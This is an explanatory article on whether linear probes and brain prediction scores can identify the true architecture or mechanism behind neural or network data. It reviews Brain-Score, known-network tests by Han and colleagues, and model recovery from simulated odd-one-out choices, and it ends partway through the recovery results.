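# Can a linear probe identify the true model of a brain or network?

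## Linear probes, brain prediction scores and what it means to identify a model

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. A training procedure adjusts the connections between the units until the network performs some task, such as naming the object in a photograph. Neuroscientists use these networks as models of parts of the brain, especially the ventral visual stream, the series of areas (V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, or IT) that supports object recognition in humans and monkeys. To judge a model, they usually show the same images to an animal and to the network, fit a linear map from the network's activations to the recorded neural responses, and check how well the map predicts responses to images left out of the fit. The fitted map is a kind of linear probe. Researchers often call the network with the best predictions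 the best current model of the brain area. Whether they are right depends on what a good linear fit can establish and on what people mean by "best model".

### From activations to a score

Suppose researchers present n stimuli to a candidate model and to the target, the system it is meant to explain. The model's activations in one layer form a matrix X with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. The target's responses form a matrix Y with the same rows and one column per recorded neuron. Researchers don't expect each unit to match the neuron in the same column, so they need a way to relate the two sets of columns. They usually choose a weight matrix W that makes XW close to Y. Each column of W contains the weights for predicting one neuron's responses as a weighted sum of unit activations. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models*, treat this map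 partly as a stand-in for measurement, since electrodes sample only some neurons and brain scanners average over small patches of tissue.

A network layer often has more units than the experiment has stimuli. Infinitely many choices of W can then reproduce the training data exactly, noise included, and nothing in the data favours one over another. Ridge regression gets round this by adding a penalty for large weights:

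Ŵ = argmin over W of ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For any λ above zero, the only solution is Ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty amounts to a prior assumption that the weights follow a normal distribution centered on zero.

A flexible fit can match the data that produced it closely and still predict new data poorly, so the score has to come from held-out stimuli. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) use a typical procedure in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. They divide the images into five parts, fit on four and predict the fifth, repeating this until each part has been predicted. Within each training set, they use a four-way split to choose λ from five values between 0.01 and 100. They compute Pearson's r, the correlation between predicted and actual responses, for each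 target unit, and take the median over units as the layer's linear predictivity. As Kriegeskorte and Douglas stress, a map can generalize to fresh measurements of the same images, to new images from the same collection, or to images of a different kind, and the score supports claims about the model only for the kind of generalization tested.

Neurons also respond a little differently each time the same image appears, which means that even a perfect model would fall short of r = 1. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given that variability. Researchers estimate it by splitting the repeated trials in half and correlating the halves. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, apply this correction to their behavioural data:

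r = r_st / √(r_ss · r_tt)

The numerator is the raw correlation between candidate and target, r_tt is the correlation between the two halves of the target's data, and r_ss is the same quantity for the candidate. A network that always gives the same output for the same input has r_ss = 1. For such a network, if the raw correlation is 0.60 and the two halves of the target's data correlate at 0.64, the corrected score is 0.60/√0.64 = 0.75. For a single neuron, the correction multiplies every candidate's score by the same factor, so it changes the estimate of how much remains unexplained but not the order of the candidates.

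Researchers must also choose which layer of the network to compare with which brain area, and most often they try every layer and keep the best. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, layers in the first half of an object-recognition network predicted V4 better than later layers did, while later layers were better for IT. Many researchers have taken this kind of ordering as a sign that network depth mirrors the visual hierarchy, but the ordering doesn't always appear. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* assigned V1 and V4 to the same layer in an untrained network and in networks trained on some tasks, such as jigsaw puzzles. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly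 on scans of human areas V1 to V4 and obtained models without the expected hierarchy.

### Brain-Score as a ranking procedure

Brain-Score, the benchmark that Schrimpf and colleagues launched in 2018, uses these steps to rank networks publicly. Its first version used recordings from 88 neurons in V4 and 168 in IT, taken from two macaques that passively viewed 2,560 images. Each image showed a single object pasted onto a natural background and appeared about 50 times, for a tenth of a second each time. For each network, Schrimpf and colleagues first compressed the activations to 1,000 principal components, the directions along which they vary most. They then fitted each neuron by partial least squares, a method related to ridge regression that limits overfitting by building its predictions from a few combined features (here 25). The median correlation over neurons, averaged over several splits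 of the images, gave one score for V4 and one for IT. A behavioural score measured whether the same images were hard for the network and for people. The overall Brain-Score was the mean of the three scores, and DenseNet-169, CORnet-S and ResNet-101 ranked highest in the first version.

A ranking of this kind involves several decisions that have little to do with the brain. In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) say they weight all benchmarks equally because any other weighting seemed arbitrary for the time being. They also ask each entrant to commit to a correspondence between layers and brain areas, so that the model makes definite predictions that data can refute. To guard against models that merely suit one data set, they keep adding more data sets. The basic procedure remains in use. A Stanford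 lecture on a toolkit called BBScore covers the same steps of learning a mapping, measuring r and comparing models, layers and areas. The toolkit offers more than 60 pretrained models and 21 metrics.

### The other linear probe

In AI interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, a "linear probe" is usually a classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a network f that has already learned some task, with activations f_l(x) at layer l on input x. A researcher then trains a separate classifier g to map f_l(x) to a label z. For instance, the network might judge whether a text is favourable, while the classifier is trained to identify from its activations which words are nouns and which are verbs. This concept probe predicts a label that a person chose, whereas a brain-prediction regression predicts the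 activity of another system. Neuroscientists call the concept probe a decoding model and the regression onto neural responses an encoding model.

Success in both cases means, more or less, that the information is linearly available, so a weighted sum of activations is enough to recover it. This is a real finding, since a downstream neuron could in principle compute the same sum. But people tend to conclude more from it than it supports, and research on concept probes has explained in some detail why those stronger conclusions don't follow.

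One problem is that a probe can learn the task itself. Belinkov describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who gave words random labels and trained a probe on those. A probe can solve that task only by memorizing the labels, so the gap between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on the random ones, which they call selectivity, is a better guide than accuracy alone. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity and nonlinear ones low selectivity, which is a good reason to keep probes linear. Networks with random weights are another baseline, since probes can decode a fair amount from those too.

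A larger problem is that a probe can find information the network doesn't use. Activations can carry what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later layers never use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so that the property could not help with the task, and found that a probe could still learn to predict it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed a language model's activations at one sentence in a short list and asked the model which sentence it was. A linear probe could recover the location even when the model answered wrongly. To show that a network uses the information, researchers have to intervene. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes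 one such method, due to Elazar and colleagues, in which researchers find the direction the probe relies on, delete it from the activations, and measure how much the model's performance changes.

Brain prediction scores have a similar limitation. A high score means that weighted sums of the candidate's units come close to the target's responses on the stimuli tested. It doesn't show how either system computed those responses. Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that decoding, likewise, "reveals the products, not the process of brain computation". A high score also doesn't show that the candidate's units are the right features, because many different sets of features have the same weighted sums. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use Diedrichsen's term "feature fallacy" for inferring from a good prediction that the particular features are right.

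### Four things one might identify

People who say that a score identifies a model can mean quite different things by it:

- which network, on a closed list of candidates, generated the data;
- which design family the target belongs to, for example convolution (the same small filter applied across the whole image) or attention (each part of the input weighted by its relevance to the others);
- which layer or brain area the responses come from;
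- what mechanism produced them.

Picking the right network from a list also identifies its design family, but only if the right network is on the list. Even then, when Han and colleagues test whether scores pick out the correct network, they mostly count a candidate as correct if it shares the target's architecture and training data, even though it started from different random weights and so ended up with different connections. No list of candidates contains the true model of a brain. Schrimpf and colleagues write that existing models are "almost surely incorrect in some way", so the most one can hope for is to find the nearest candidate, by some measure that still has to be defined.

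Finding the right layer or area is a more modest achievement, since a network could reproduce the ordering from V1 to IT and be wrong about nearly everything else. A claim about mechanism is the most demanding, and the word is ambiguous. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends the three levels of the vision scientist David Marr and illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the machine adds. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from the right and carry. At the implementation level, it does this with gears or silicon. A claim about mechanism concerns the algorithm or the implementation, and a design family does not determine the algorithm. The paper cites experiments by Geirhos and others in which convolutional networks recognized objects more by texture than by shape, and a different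 training regime reduced that bias.

### The usual inference

The step from leaderboard to brain is seldom written out as an argument. Schrimpf and colleagues came close in 2018 when they wrote that whichever networks come nearest to the brain in function will also have the mechanisms "most like those used by the brain". Spelled out, the reasoning needs three premises:

- **Premise 1:** A high score reflects a representation that candidate and target share.
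- **Premise 2:** The right candidate, or the nearest one available, gets the highest score.
- **Premise 3:** Differences in score track differences in mechanism.

The case for CORnet-S relies on this inference. CORnet-S is a shallow network with recurrent connections, meaning that an area's output feeds back into the same area. In *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) compared many variants of its circuitry, found that recurrence was the main factor predicting a higher Brain-Score, and presented the network as the best current model of the ventral stream. They had independent reasons to expect recurrence in the brain, which helps their case, but counting the score itself as evidence for recurrence requires premise 3.

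The best case for the inference starts from the difficulty of predicting IT responses, which are highly nonlinear functions of the image. A neuron may respond to faces across large changes in position, size and lighting, and no weighted sum of pixels behaves like that. A linear map cannot add the missing nonlinearity, so a candidate that predicts IT up to a linear map must already have computed something close to the right nonlinear features. Given all the functions a network could compute, that is unlikely to happen by chance.

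*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) provided strong empirical evidence for this argument. The team generated thousands of small convolutional networks and measured how well each one categorized objects in a difficult image set and how well it predicted responses at 168 recording sites in IT. Among networks with randomly drawn settings, the two measures correlated at r = 0.55. Among networks selected for categorization alone, the correlation rose to 0.78, and the best of these predicted IT as well as networks selected directly for predicting IT. The team then built a larger four-layer network that matched human performance. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT (the part that is not trial-to-trial noise), nearly double the figure for the best comparison model. The layer below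 the top predicted 51.7% in V4, against 34.1% for the best control. The team fitted only the final linear weights to neural data.

They also tested the most obvious deflationary explanation, that any system good at categories would predict IT. A hypothetical observer with perfect knowledge of every category label predicted IT less well than the network did and explained almost nothing in V4. This makes premise 1 quite plausible for these networks and these images, but it gives less support to the other two premises. All the networks in the large search were convolutional, so the correlation shows that better-performing convolutional networks predict IT better, but not how they compare with other kinds of model. About half of the explainable variance also remained unexplained, and a rival mechanism could account for it.

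Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2018 that the link between task performance and brain prediction weakened once networks passed about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Networks of very different design now often reach nearly equal brain prediction scores, which some theorists would expect if a hard enough task leaves only one good solution. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) challenges premise 3 more directly. In a simulated zebrafish, an automated search led by a language model found models with state-of-the-art accuracy on held-out data that failed on stimuli of a different kind, because they relied on statistical shortcuts and had not recovered the circuit. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee a correct mechanism, although *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) argues that there is no inherent trade-off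 between the two.

Premise 2 is harder to test with brain data. If a convolutional network outscores a recurrent one on IT, the convolutional network may be closer to the true model, or the scoring method may simply favour it. Recordings from a monkey cannot distinguish these possibilities, because nobody knows which network should score higher.

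## Tests in which a known network stands in for the brain

Very different networks can get similar scores on real neural recordings. Han and colleagues used Brain-Score to evaluate 15 networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Eleven were convolutional and four were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to combine information across them. The standard deviation of the scores across the 15 networks was only 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. V1 was the exception: the top three networks there were VOneNets, whose first stage imitates known properties of V1 neurons, and they did significantly better than the rest. The score therefore responds to some design choices, but over most of the ventral stream it barely separates convolutional networks from transformers.

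### Near-ties in human brains

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine convolutional networks with brain scans of 24 people who had viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. The networks had between 8 and 201 layers and between 1.2 million and 138 million parameters. Storrs and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two systems' tables of distances between stimuli. They reduced each layer to 100 principal components, weighted the components to best reproduce the distances in human inferior temporal cortex (IT), and then combined the layers in a similar way. They tested the result on images and people not used in the fitting.

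After training and fitting, the networks explained 48% of the explainable variance on average. Storrs and colleagues judged the remaining differences between networks against the variation between people, and all 36 pairs were equivalent by that standard. The standard is fairly easy to meet because measurement noise makes people look more different from one another than they are. Still, neither a network's depth nor its accuracy on ImageNet was significantly related to how well it matched IT.

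Much of this agreement appeared only after the fit. Before Storrs and colleagues reweighted the components within each layer, 8 of the 36 pairs differed by more than the variation between people, and the trained networks explained only about a fifth of the explainable variance. Storrs and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the networks had learned the right features in the wrong proportions. They may be right, but a flexible fit could also hide differences that a stricter comparison would show.

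All nine of those networks were convolutional, but Conwell and others reported in a 2021 workshop paper, *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, that the result extends to other designs. They compared 72 networks with scans of 16 regions of the human visual system and found that even removing convolution had very little effect on the fit. The task a network had learned mattered more. In 2024, Conwell, Prince and colleagues published a larger study that held some factors fixed while varying others. According to the summary in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026), convolutional networks and transformers matched the human ventral stream about equally well when their training was the same, and the training objective and training images had more influence than architecture.

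Newer networks still tie. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, tested 47 image and video models on brain scans of ten people watching three-second clips. They called a model effectively equivalent to the winner if its average score fell inside the winner's 95% confidence interval, and most brain areas had several such models. V-JEPA 2, a family of transformers trained on video without labels, scored highest overall. A convolutional network trained to match photographs with captions and a transformer trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes were close behind. The 26 lowest-scoring models were all ResNet-50s that had learned various tasks from pictures of indoor scenes. The caption-trained network near the top was also a ResNet-50, so in this case the score separated networks with the same architecture by what they had learned.

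The networks may be nearly tied because they are equally good models of visual cortex, or because the scoring method misses important differences between them. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, give some support to the idea that they are equally good. They found that networks with different designs, tasks and training data share a set of dimensions, and that these shared dimensions match the human brain best. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of them hardly changed its similarity to the brain.

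But equal scores can also hide real differences. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) measured how accurately each network predicted a brain area's responses and which dimensions of those responses it recovered. Across 29 pairs of networks, one trained and one random with the same architecture, prediction accuracy differed by only 0.0024 on average. In 23 of those pairs, the recovered dimensions differed by more than a threshold taken from comparisons between human brains, and in 21 of the 23 the trained network recovered more. It is hard to argue that a trained network and a random one are equally good models of vision, so here at least the accuracy score failed to reflect a real difference between them.

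### Replacing the brain with a network

Han and colleagues tested the method on a system whose design they already knew. Jonas and Kording had done something similar in 2017, when they applied standard neuroscience analyses to a microprocessor to see whether the analyses would reveal how it worked. Han and colleagues kept the whole brain-comparison procedure but replaced the neural recordings with activations from an artificial network. If the procedure is reliable, the candidate model with the same architecture as that network should score highest.

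They used six architectures. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, and ResNet18 also has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. CORnet-S is Kubilius and colleagues' recurrent network. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer. MLP-Mixer-B/16 also divides the image into patches, but instead of attention it uses fully connected layers that alternate between combining information across patches and across features.

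Each network in turn served as the target, with all six architectures as candidates. For five targets, the matching candidate had the same architecture and training data but different starting weights. For MLP-Mixer, the matching candidate had the same weights as the target, which should have made identification as easy as possible.

The stimuli were 3,200 images of synthetic objects, the same kind that Brain-Score uses for V4 and IT. Han and colleagues sampled 3,000 units from each target layer to imitate the limited reach of electrodes. This sample was generous, since they estimate that a typical experiment, with perhaps 400 recording sites in an area with millions of neurons, corresponds to between 1 and 200 units in a network layer. The activations also contained no noise.

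Before fitting, they compressed each candidate's activations with a random projection, which replaces the original units with a smaller number of random mixtures of them and roughly preserves the distances between images. With 3,000 images, this gives 6,862 mixtures. They preferred it to principal components because those depend on the choice of images, and they wanted to study the effect of the images separately. The rest of the procedure was the ridge regression described earlier, and each candidate's score came from its best layer.

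### Which candidate wins

For most target layers, regression identified the right architecture. But for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a candidate with the wrong architecture had the highest median score. In other layers the right candidate scored highest, but not by a statistically significant margin. Those margins were probably very small, because with 3,000 units even small differences are usually significant. For example, if scores vary across units with a standard deviation of 0.2, a difference of about 0.013 between two candidates' means meets Han and colleagues' threshold (p < 0.01).

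An earlier version of the study, from July 2022, gives more detail about VGG11. In that version, Han and colleagues tested five architectures, without CORnet-S, and fitted the regression on 90% of the images at a time. The VGG11 candidate scored highest for only three of the VGG11 target's layers, including the last two. Someone who knew only the activations and the scores would have mistaken the target for a ResNet18. The first layer of the ResNet18 target was also misidentified, because the vision transformer scored highest.

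In the most troubling mistake in the 2023 study, CORnet-S made the best predictions for some layers of a ResNet18 target. That would suggest that the target has recurrent connections, which it doesn't. The two designs are related, since a recurrent network is equivalent to a ResNet that reuses the same weights at every layer. But this ResNet18 doesn't share weights across layers, so inferring recurrence would still be wrong.

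Neuroscientists have drawn this kind of inference. Han and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kar and others that argued for recurrence in the ventral stream partly because recurrent networks predicted neural responses better. They also cite a 2021 study by Nonaka and others that found purely feedforward networks did better on a similarity measure than networks with branching or skip connections, and took this as a sign that feedforward connections are important in the brain. Either conclusion may be true. But if regression can score a recurrent model higher when the true network is feedforward, even without noise and with the true network among the candidates, then a higher score is weak evidence of recurrence in a monkey's brain.

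Han and colleagues repeated the test with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a normalized comparison of two systems' tables of similarity between stimuli. The right architecture scored highest for the targets they tested. But some wrong candidates scored nearly as high, even when the target was MLP-Mixer and the right candidate was an exact copy of it. An exact copy can score below the maximum of 1 because the test compares all of the candidate's units with only a sample of the target's. When Han and colleagues included every target unit, the copy scored exactly 1 and the right candidates generally scored clearly higher than the wrong ones.

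### The identifiability index

To express how clearly a score singles out the right architecture, Han and colleagues define an identifiability index:

Identifiability index = (score of match − mean score of the others) / (score of match + mean score of the others)

Neuroscientists use the same formula to describe how selective a neuron is, for instance for faces over other objects. If the matching candidate scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is (0.8 − 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.2/1.4, or about 0.14. The index is zero when the match's score equals the average of the others, and negative when it is lower.

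Since the index is a ratio, scores of 0.4 and 0.3 would also give 0.14. A more serious limitation is that it uses the average score of the wrong candidates, while identification depends on the highest. Suppose the five wrong candidates score 0.85, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.50. Their average is 0.6 and the index is again 0.14, yet one of them scores higher than the match. A positive index therefore shows that the right architecture scores above the average of the wrong ones, but not that picking the top score will identify it.

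### Images, depth and the number of units

Han and colleagues computed the index for four sets of images: the synthetic objects, 3,000 ImageNet photographs, 3,000 images from LAION (a collection of web images) and 135 images of texture and noise. The texture and noise images gave the lowest index for every target. They did not do well even for early layers, although Brain-Score uses such images for V1 and V2. The LAION images worked as well as the ImageNet photographs, and often better, even though all the targets had been trained on ImageNet. The test images therefore don't need to come from the target's training set, and natural image statistics may be enough.

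The small number of images may explain part of this result. With 135 images, five-fold cross-validation leaves only 108 for fitting each regression, against 2,400 or more in the other sets. Small samples are also a problem for CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) found that standard CKA is sensitive to the ratio of stimuli to units. Its scores rose across a network's layers even when the neural responses were shuffled so that they no longer matched the images. If a small sample raises every candidate's score by a similar amount, the index falls, because its denominator grows while its numerator stays about the same. Running the test with 135 photographs would separate the effect of the kind of image from the effect of the number of images.

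Brain-Score's V2 benchmark uses these texture images, so the networks may nearly tie there partly because the images do little to distinguish them. This can't be the whole explanation, since the networks also nearly tie in V4 and IT, where the images are of objects.

Deeper layers were also easier to attribute to the right architecture. This may be because the first layers of most image networks learn similar simple features, such as edges and patches of colour, and the networks differ more in later layers. If the same is true of brains, scores for IT should be more informative about architecture than scores for V1, although the near-tie in scores is closest in IT.

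Recording more units also helped. In the 2022 version, CKA identified the right network for every layer by a wide margin when all the target's units were available. With a random 1% of them, it still succeeded for most layers, but for some it chose the wrong network or gave several candidates similar scores. Electrode recordings cover far less than 1% of a brain area. Brain scanners cover whole areas but measure only coarse averages.

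### Convolution or attention?

All these tests included the right architecture among the candidates, which never happens with a brain. Researchers are also usually interested in a broader question, such as whether the visual system does something like convolution or something like attention. To test whether the method could answer that kind of question, Han and colleagues took three new targets (VGG13, ResNet34 and the transformer ViT-L/16) and compared them with 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers, leaving out any candidate with the target's exact architecture. They used ImageNet photographs to give the method its best chance. A useful score would be higher for candidates in the target's class, regardless of details such as the number of layers.

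The scores of the two classes overlapped a great deal. For each network, the table shows the number of target layers in which the class averages did not differ significantly and the number of layers that Han and colleagues list.

| Target | Layers listed | No significant difference, regression | No significant difference, CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| ResNet34 | 18 | 6 | 7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 | 1 | 7 |

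CKA did better than regression when the candidates included the right architecture, but for two of these three targets it leaves more layers undecided than regression does. Success at recognizing a particular network therefore doesn't guarantee that a measure can recognize a class of networks.

The class averages differed significantly in most layers, but a researcher who tests one or two networks from each class doesn't see those averages. When the classes overlap, the result depends on which networks are tested, and one could easily pick a convolutional network that scores lower than a transformer on a convolutional target. Leaving out the target's exact architecture was also a fairly mild restriction, because close relatives remained. The candidates for a VGG13 target still included VGG11 and VGG16, and those for a ViT-L/16 target still included ViT-B/16. On the other hand, some of the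 transformers tested, such as Swin, use design features from convolutional networks, which makes the two classes harder to distinguish.

Gamal, Ehab and colleagues (2024) found the same mixture of success and failure with other families of networks. In *Dynamics Based Neural Encoding with Inter-Intra Region Connectivity*, they showed short videos to more than 35 candidate networks and used four known targets to test whether regression could distinguish networks trained on single images from networks trained on video. For the two transformers, ViT-B (images) and MViT-B (video), the target's own family predicted it better. For ResNet-50, an image network, the target's own family had the higher average, but the difference was significant in only three layers. For the video version of ResNet-50, the difference was significant in all but the early layers. Gamal and colleagues conclude that identification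 is possible "to a certain level". They also found that video networks predict most areas of human visual cortex better than image networks do. The tests on known targets make that finding more credible, though more so as a claim about averages than about any one network.

*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different similarity measures separate known families of networks. The study grouped 35 networks trained on ImageNet by architecture and by whether training used labels, then checked whether networks from the same family came out as more similar than networks from different families. Given a random same-family pair and a random different-family pair, linear predictivity gives the same-family pair the higher similarity about 81% of the time, and RSA does so about 93% of the time. The statistic d′, which divides the gap between the average similarities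 within and between families by their typical spread, was 2.02 for linear predictivity and 3.95 for RSA.

A d′ above 2 is conventionally considered strong, so linear predictivity does detect these differences. But it is the least sensitive of the four measures that Wu and colleagues tried, and many of the near-ties on brain data were found with it. Their result suggests that the ties come partly from the measure. They acknowledge that they assumed a good measure should separate the families. Networks from different families may sometimes converge on similar representations, in which case a measure that rates them as similar is correct.

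### From known networks back to brains

Han and colleagues' optimistic reading of their results is that regression and CKA identify architectures reasonably well under ideal conditions, and better in deeper layers. More natural images and more recorded neurons should improve identification further. Their pessimistic reading is that success varies with the target and the images, and that scores for convolution and attention overlap in almost all layers, so even this basic difference in design has little influence on the score.

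Both readings fit the data, but which one matters depends on how the score is used. Regression works fairly well for identifying which of six specific networks produced a set of noise-free activations, and CKA works better. Asking whether the brain uses attention is more like the test with 26 candidates, where the pessimistic reading is closer to the truth. Han and colleagues conclude that architecture probably needs to be tested separately, with the standard experimental tools of neuroscience, and that prediction scores will give little guidance. They mention a study by Chang and others in which the best predictor of IT responses to faces was a "2D morphable model", which requires operations that neurons have no obvious way to implement.

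They also find that AlexNet, as a candidate, predicts the macaque recordings about as well as it predicts another AlexNet trained from a different seed, and sometimes slightly better. Other networks show similar results. Taken at face value, this would mean that AlexNet resembles a monkey's visual cortex as closely as it resembles another AlexNet, which is implausible.

The comparison is rough because the brain scores and the network scores involve different numbers of units and, for V1 and V2, different images. Some targets are also easier to predict. A neuron that responds only to the presence of a face may be easier to predict than a unit deep in AlexNet that responds to an odd mixture of textures. Equal scores, such as a correlation of 0.6 for two different targets, therefore do not imply equal similarity.

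A score below the noise ceiling doesn't show that a model has the wrong architecture, although researchers often treat the gap as a measure of what the model gets wrong. An AlexNet falls well short of perfectly predicting another AlexNet trained on the same data, even when there is no noise and the ceiling is 1. Since the two networks share an architecture and training data, the shortfall comes from differences in their learned connections and from the limits of a fit on a few thousand images. A brain model with exactly the right architecture would presumably fall short for the same reasons. A network with the wrong architecture may also score as well as one with the right architecture.

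The ideal conditions also make the failures more informative than the successes. If regression confuses ResNet18 with CORnet-S when the data are perfect and the right answer is among the candidates, there is little reason to expect it to do better with data from a monkey's brain. The successes are harder to generalize to brains, partly because one of the six candidates in the main test was always right. With a brain, some network will still get the highest score even if all of them are badly wrong.

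Another reason is that all six candidates had the same training data as the target, and the matching one also had the same architecture. Architecture was therefore the main systematic difference between the candidates. When the target is a monkey's brain, no candidate has had the same visual experience. If training data influence brain scores more than architecture does, as Conwell and colleagues found in 2024, a network with the wrong architecture could score highest because its training happened to suit the brain better. The known-network test is easier than the real problem in this respect, but it may be harder in another, because six networks that learned the same task from the same photographs are probably more alike than candidates chosen at random.

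Noise and small samples make it harder to identify the right model. In the example above, which used 3,000 noise-free units, two candidates had to differ by about 0.013 for the difference to be significant. The same calculation with 168 neurons, the number of IT neurons in the first version of Brain-Score, gives about 0.06, more than three times the standard deviation of 0.016 that Han and colleagues found among networks in IT. A test that compares the candidates neuron by neuron would be more sensitive, but each neuron's responses also vary from trial to trial. Measuring how often the right model still wins under these conditions requires simulated data that include the noise.

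## Recovering the right model from noisy human-like choices

Brain recordings are hard to simulate realistically because noise is correlated across neurons, so a simulation has to match those correlations as well as the amount of noise. Human choices are easier to simulate. If a model assigns a probability to each possible answer, a random draw from those probabilities can stand in for one person's response. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used such draws to run a large test of model recovery with realistic noise. They generated choices from a known network, compared 20 networks on those choices as if people had made them, and checked whether the network that generated the choices scored highest.

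### The odd-one-out task

The human data come from THINGS, a collection of photographs of recognizable objects. Hebart and others showed people three photographs at a time, from a set of 1,854, and asked which was the odd one out. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reports that the data set contains 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people. Each answer implies that the person found the other two photographs the most similar pair. An advantage of the task is that people don't have to agree on how to use a rating scale.

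Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, had already used these data to compare networks with and without a fitted linear map. The map improved predictions substantially. With it, the top two networks were nearly tied, although they were very different. One was trained to match images with text, and the other was a vision transformer trained to classify images. Avitan and Golan took this near-tie as a warning that the fit might be hiding differences between networks, and tested nearly the same procedure.

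### From activations to a choice

Let X be the table of a network's activations in its last layer before any output labels, with one row for each image and one column for each of the p units. The linear probe is a p × p matrix W, and XW contains the transformed activations. The similarity of every pair of images then follows:

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ = XWWᵀXᵀ

Each entry of S is an inner product: multiply the two images' transformed activations unit by unit and add up the results. If W is the identity matrix, S describes the unmodified network. For images a, b and c, the model's probability that a person picks a is

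P(a is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

This is a softmax rule, which turns the three similarities into choice probabilities. The more similar b and c are, the more likely a is to be picked as the odd one out. The temperature T sets how random the choices are.

For example, suppose a network has only two units, one that responds to animals and one to white things. A white poodle has activations (1, 1), a grey wolf (1, 0) and a white teapot (0, 1). Without any fitting, the poodle has a similarity of 1 to both the wolf and the teapot, and the wolf and the teapot have a similarity of 0. With T = 1, the model picks the teapot 42% of the time, the wolf 42% and the poodle 16%.

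Most people would presumably pick the teapot. A W that multiplies the animal unit by 1.5 and the white unit by 0.5 changes the three similarities to 2.25, 0.25 and 0. The probabilities become 81% for the teapot, 11% for the wolf and 8% for the poodle. This W keeps the network's features but changes their relative weights to fit human judgments better. A full W can also mix units.

Avitan and Golan choose the W that makes the observed choices most probable, with a penalty against overfitting. An ordinary ridge penalty pulls W towards zero, where all three answers become equally likely. Their penalty pulls W towards the nearest multiple of the identity matrix, so a heavily penalized fit reverts to the unmodified network.

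### Matching human inconsistency

People often disagree about the odd one out. For 1,000 of the triplets, the THINGS data include answers from about 30 people per triplet. Avitan and Golan removed one person's answer at a time and predicted it from the majority of the others. These predictions were correct 67.8% of the time, which is their noise ceiling.

They then adjusted T for each fitted network until the average probability of its most likely answer on those 1,000 triplets was also 67.8%. In the poodle example, the top answer has a probability of 81% at T = 1 and 59% at T = 2, so a T slightly below 1.5 would match the 67.8% ceiling if this were the only triplet.

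This calibration makes every network as inconsistent as people are. The usual method makes a probabilistic model less confident if it predicts people poorly, so the networks that fit people worst would generate the noisiest choices and would be harder to identify for that reason alone. The noise here also includes disagreement between people, because each artificial answer is drawn independently, without simulating individual participants with their own tastes.

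### One generator, twenty candidates

The 20 networks included convolutional networks and vision transformers. Some had learned to classify images, some to match images with text, and others had learned from images alone. Each simulation had four steps:

1. Avitan and Golan fitted one network, the generator, to 4.5 million human choices and set its temperature as above.
2. They drew new triplets that were not in the human data and sampled one answer to each from the generator.
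3. They fitted all 20 networks to these artificial answers from scratch, including the generator, which lost the W it had learned from the human data.
4. They measured how well each network predicted answers about images that had played no part in its fit, and averaged the result over three ways of dividing up the images.

Recovery succeeded if the generator had the highest accuracy. Each of the 20 networks served as generator 30 times, with different random triplets, giving 600 simulations for each amount of data. Avitan and Golan tried 18 amounts, from 50 to 4.2 million training triplets. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

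Apart from the noise, this test's conditions favor recovering the right model. Unlike in most of Han and colleagues' noise-free tests, the matching candidate is the same trained network with the same features, and some W reproduces the generator's probabilities exactly, so the fitting procedure only has to find it.

### How often the right network wins

With a few thousand training triplets, the right network was identified less than 20% of the time. With about 100,000, which Avitan and Golan consider typical of a small-scale experiment, it was still identified less than half the time. The recovery rate rose with more data but levelled off, and was still below 80% at 4.2 million triplets.

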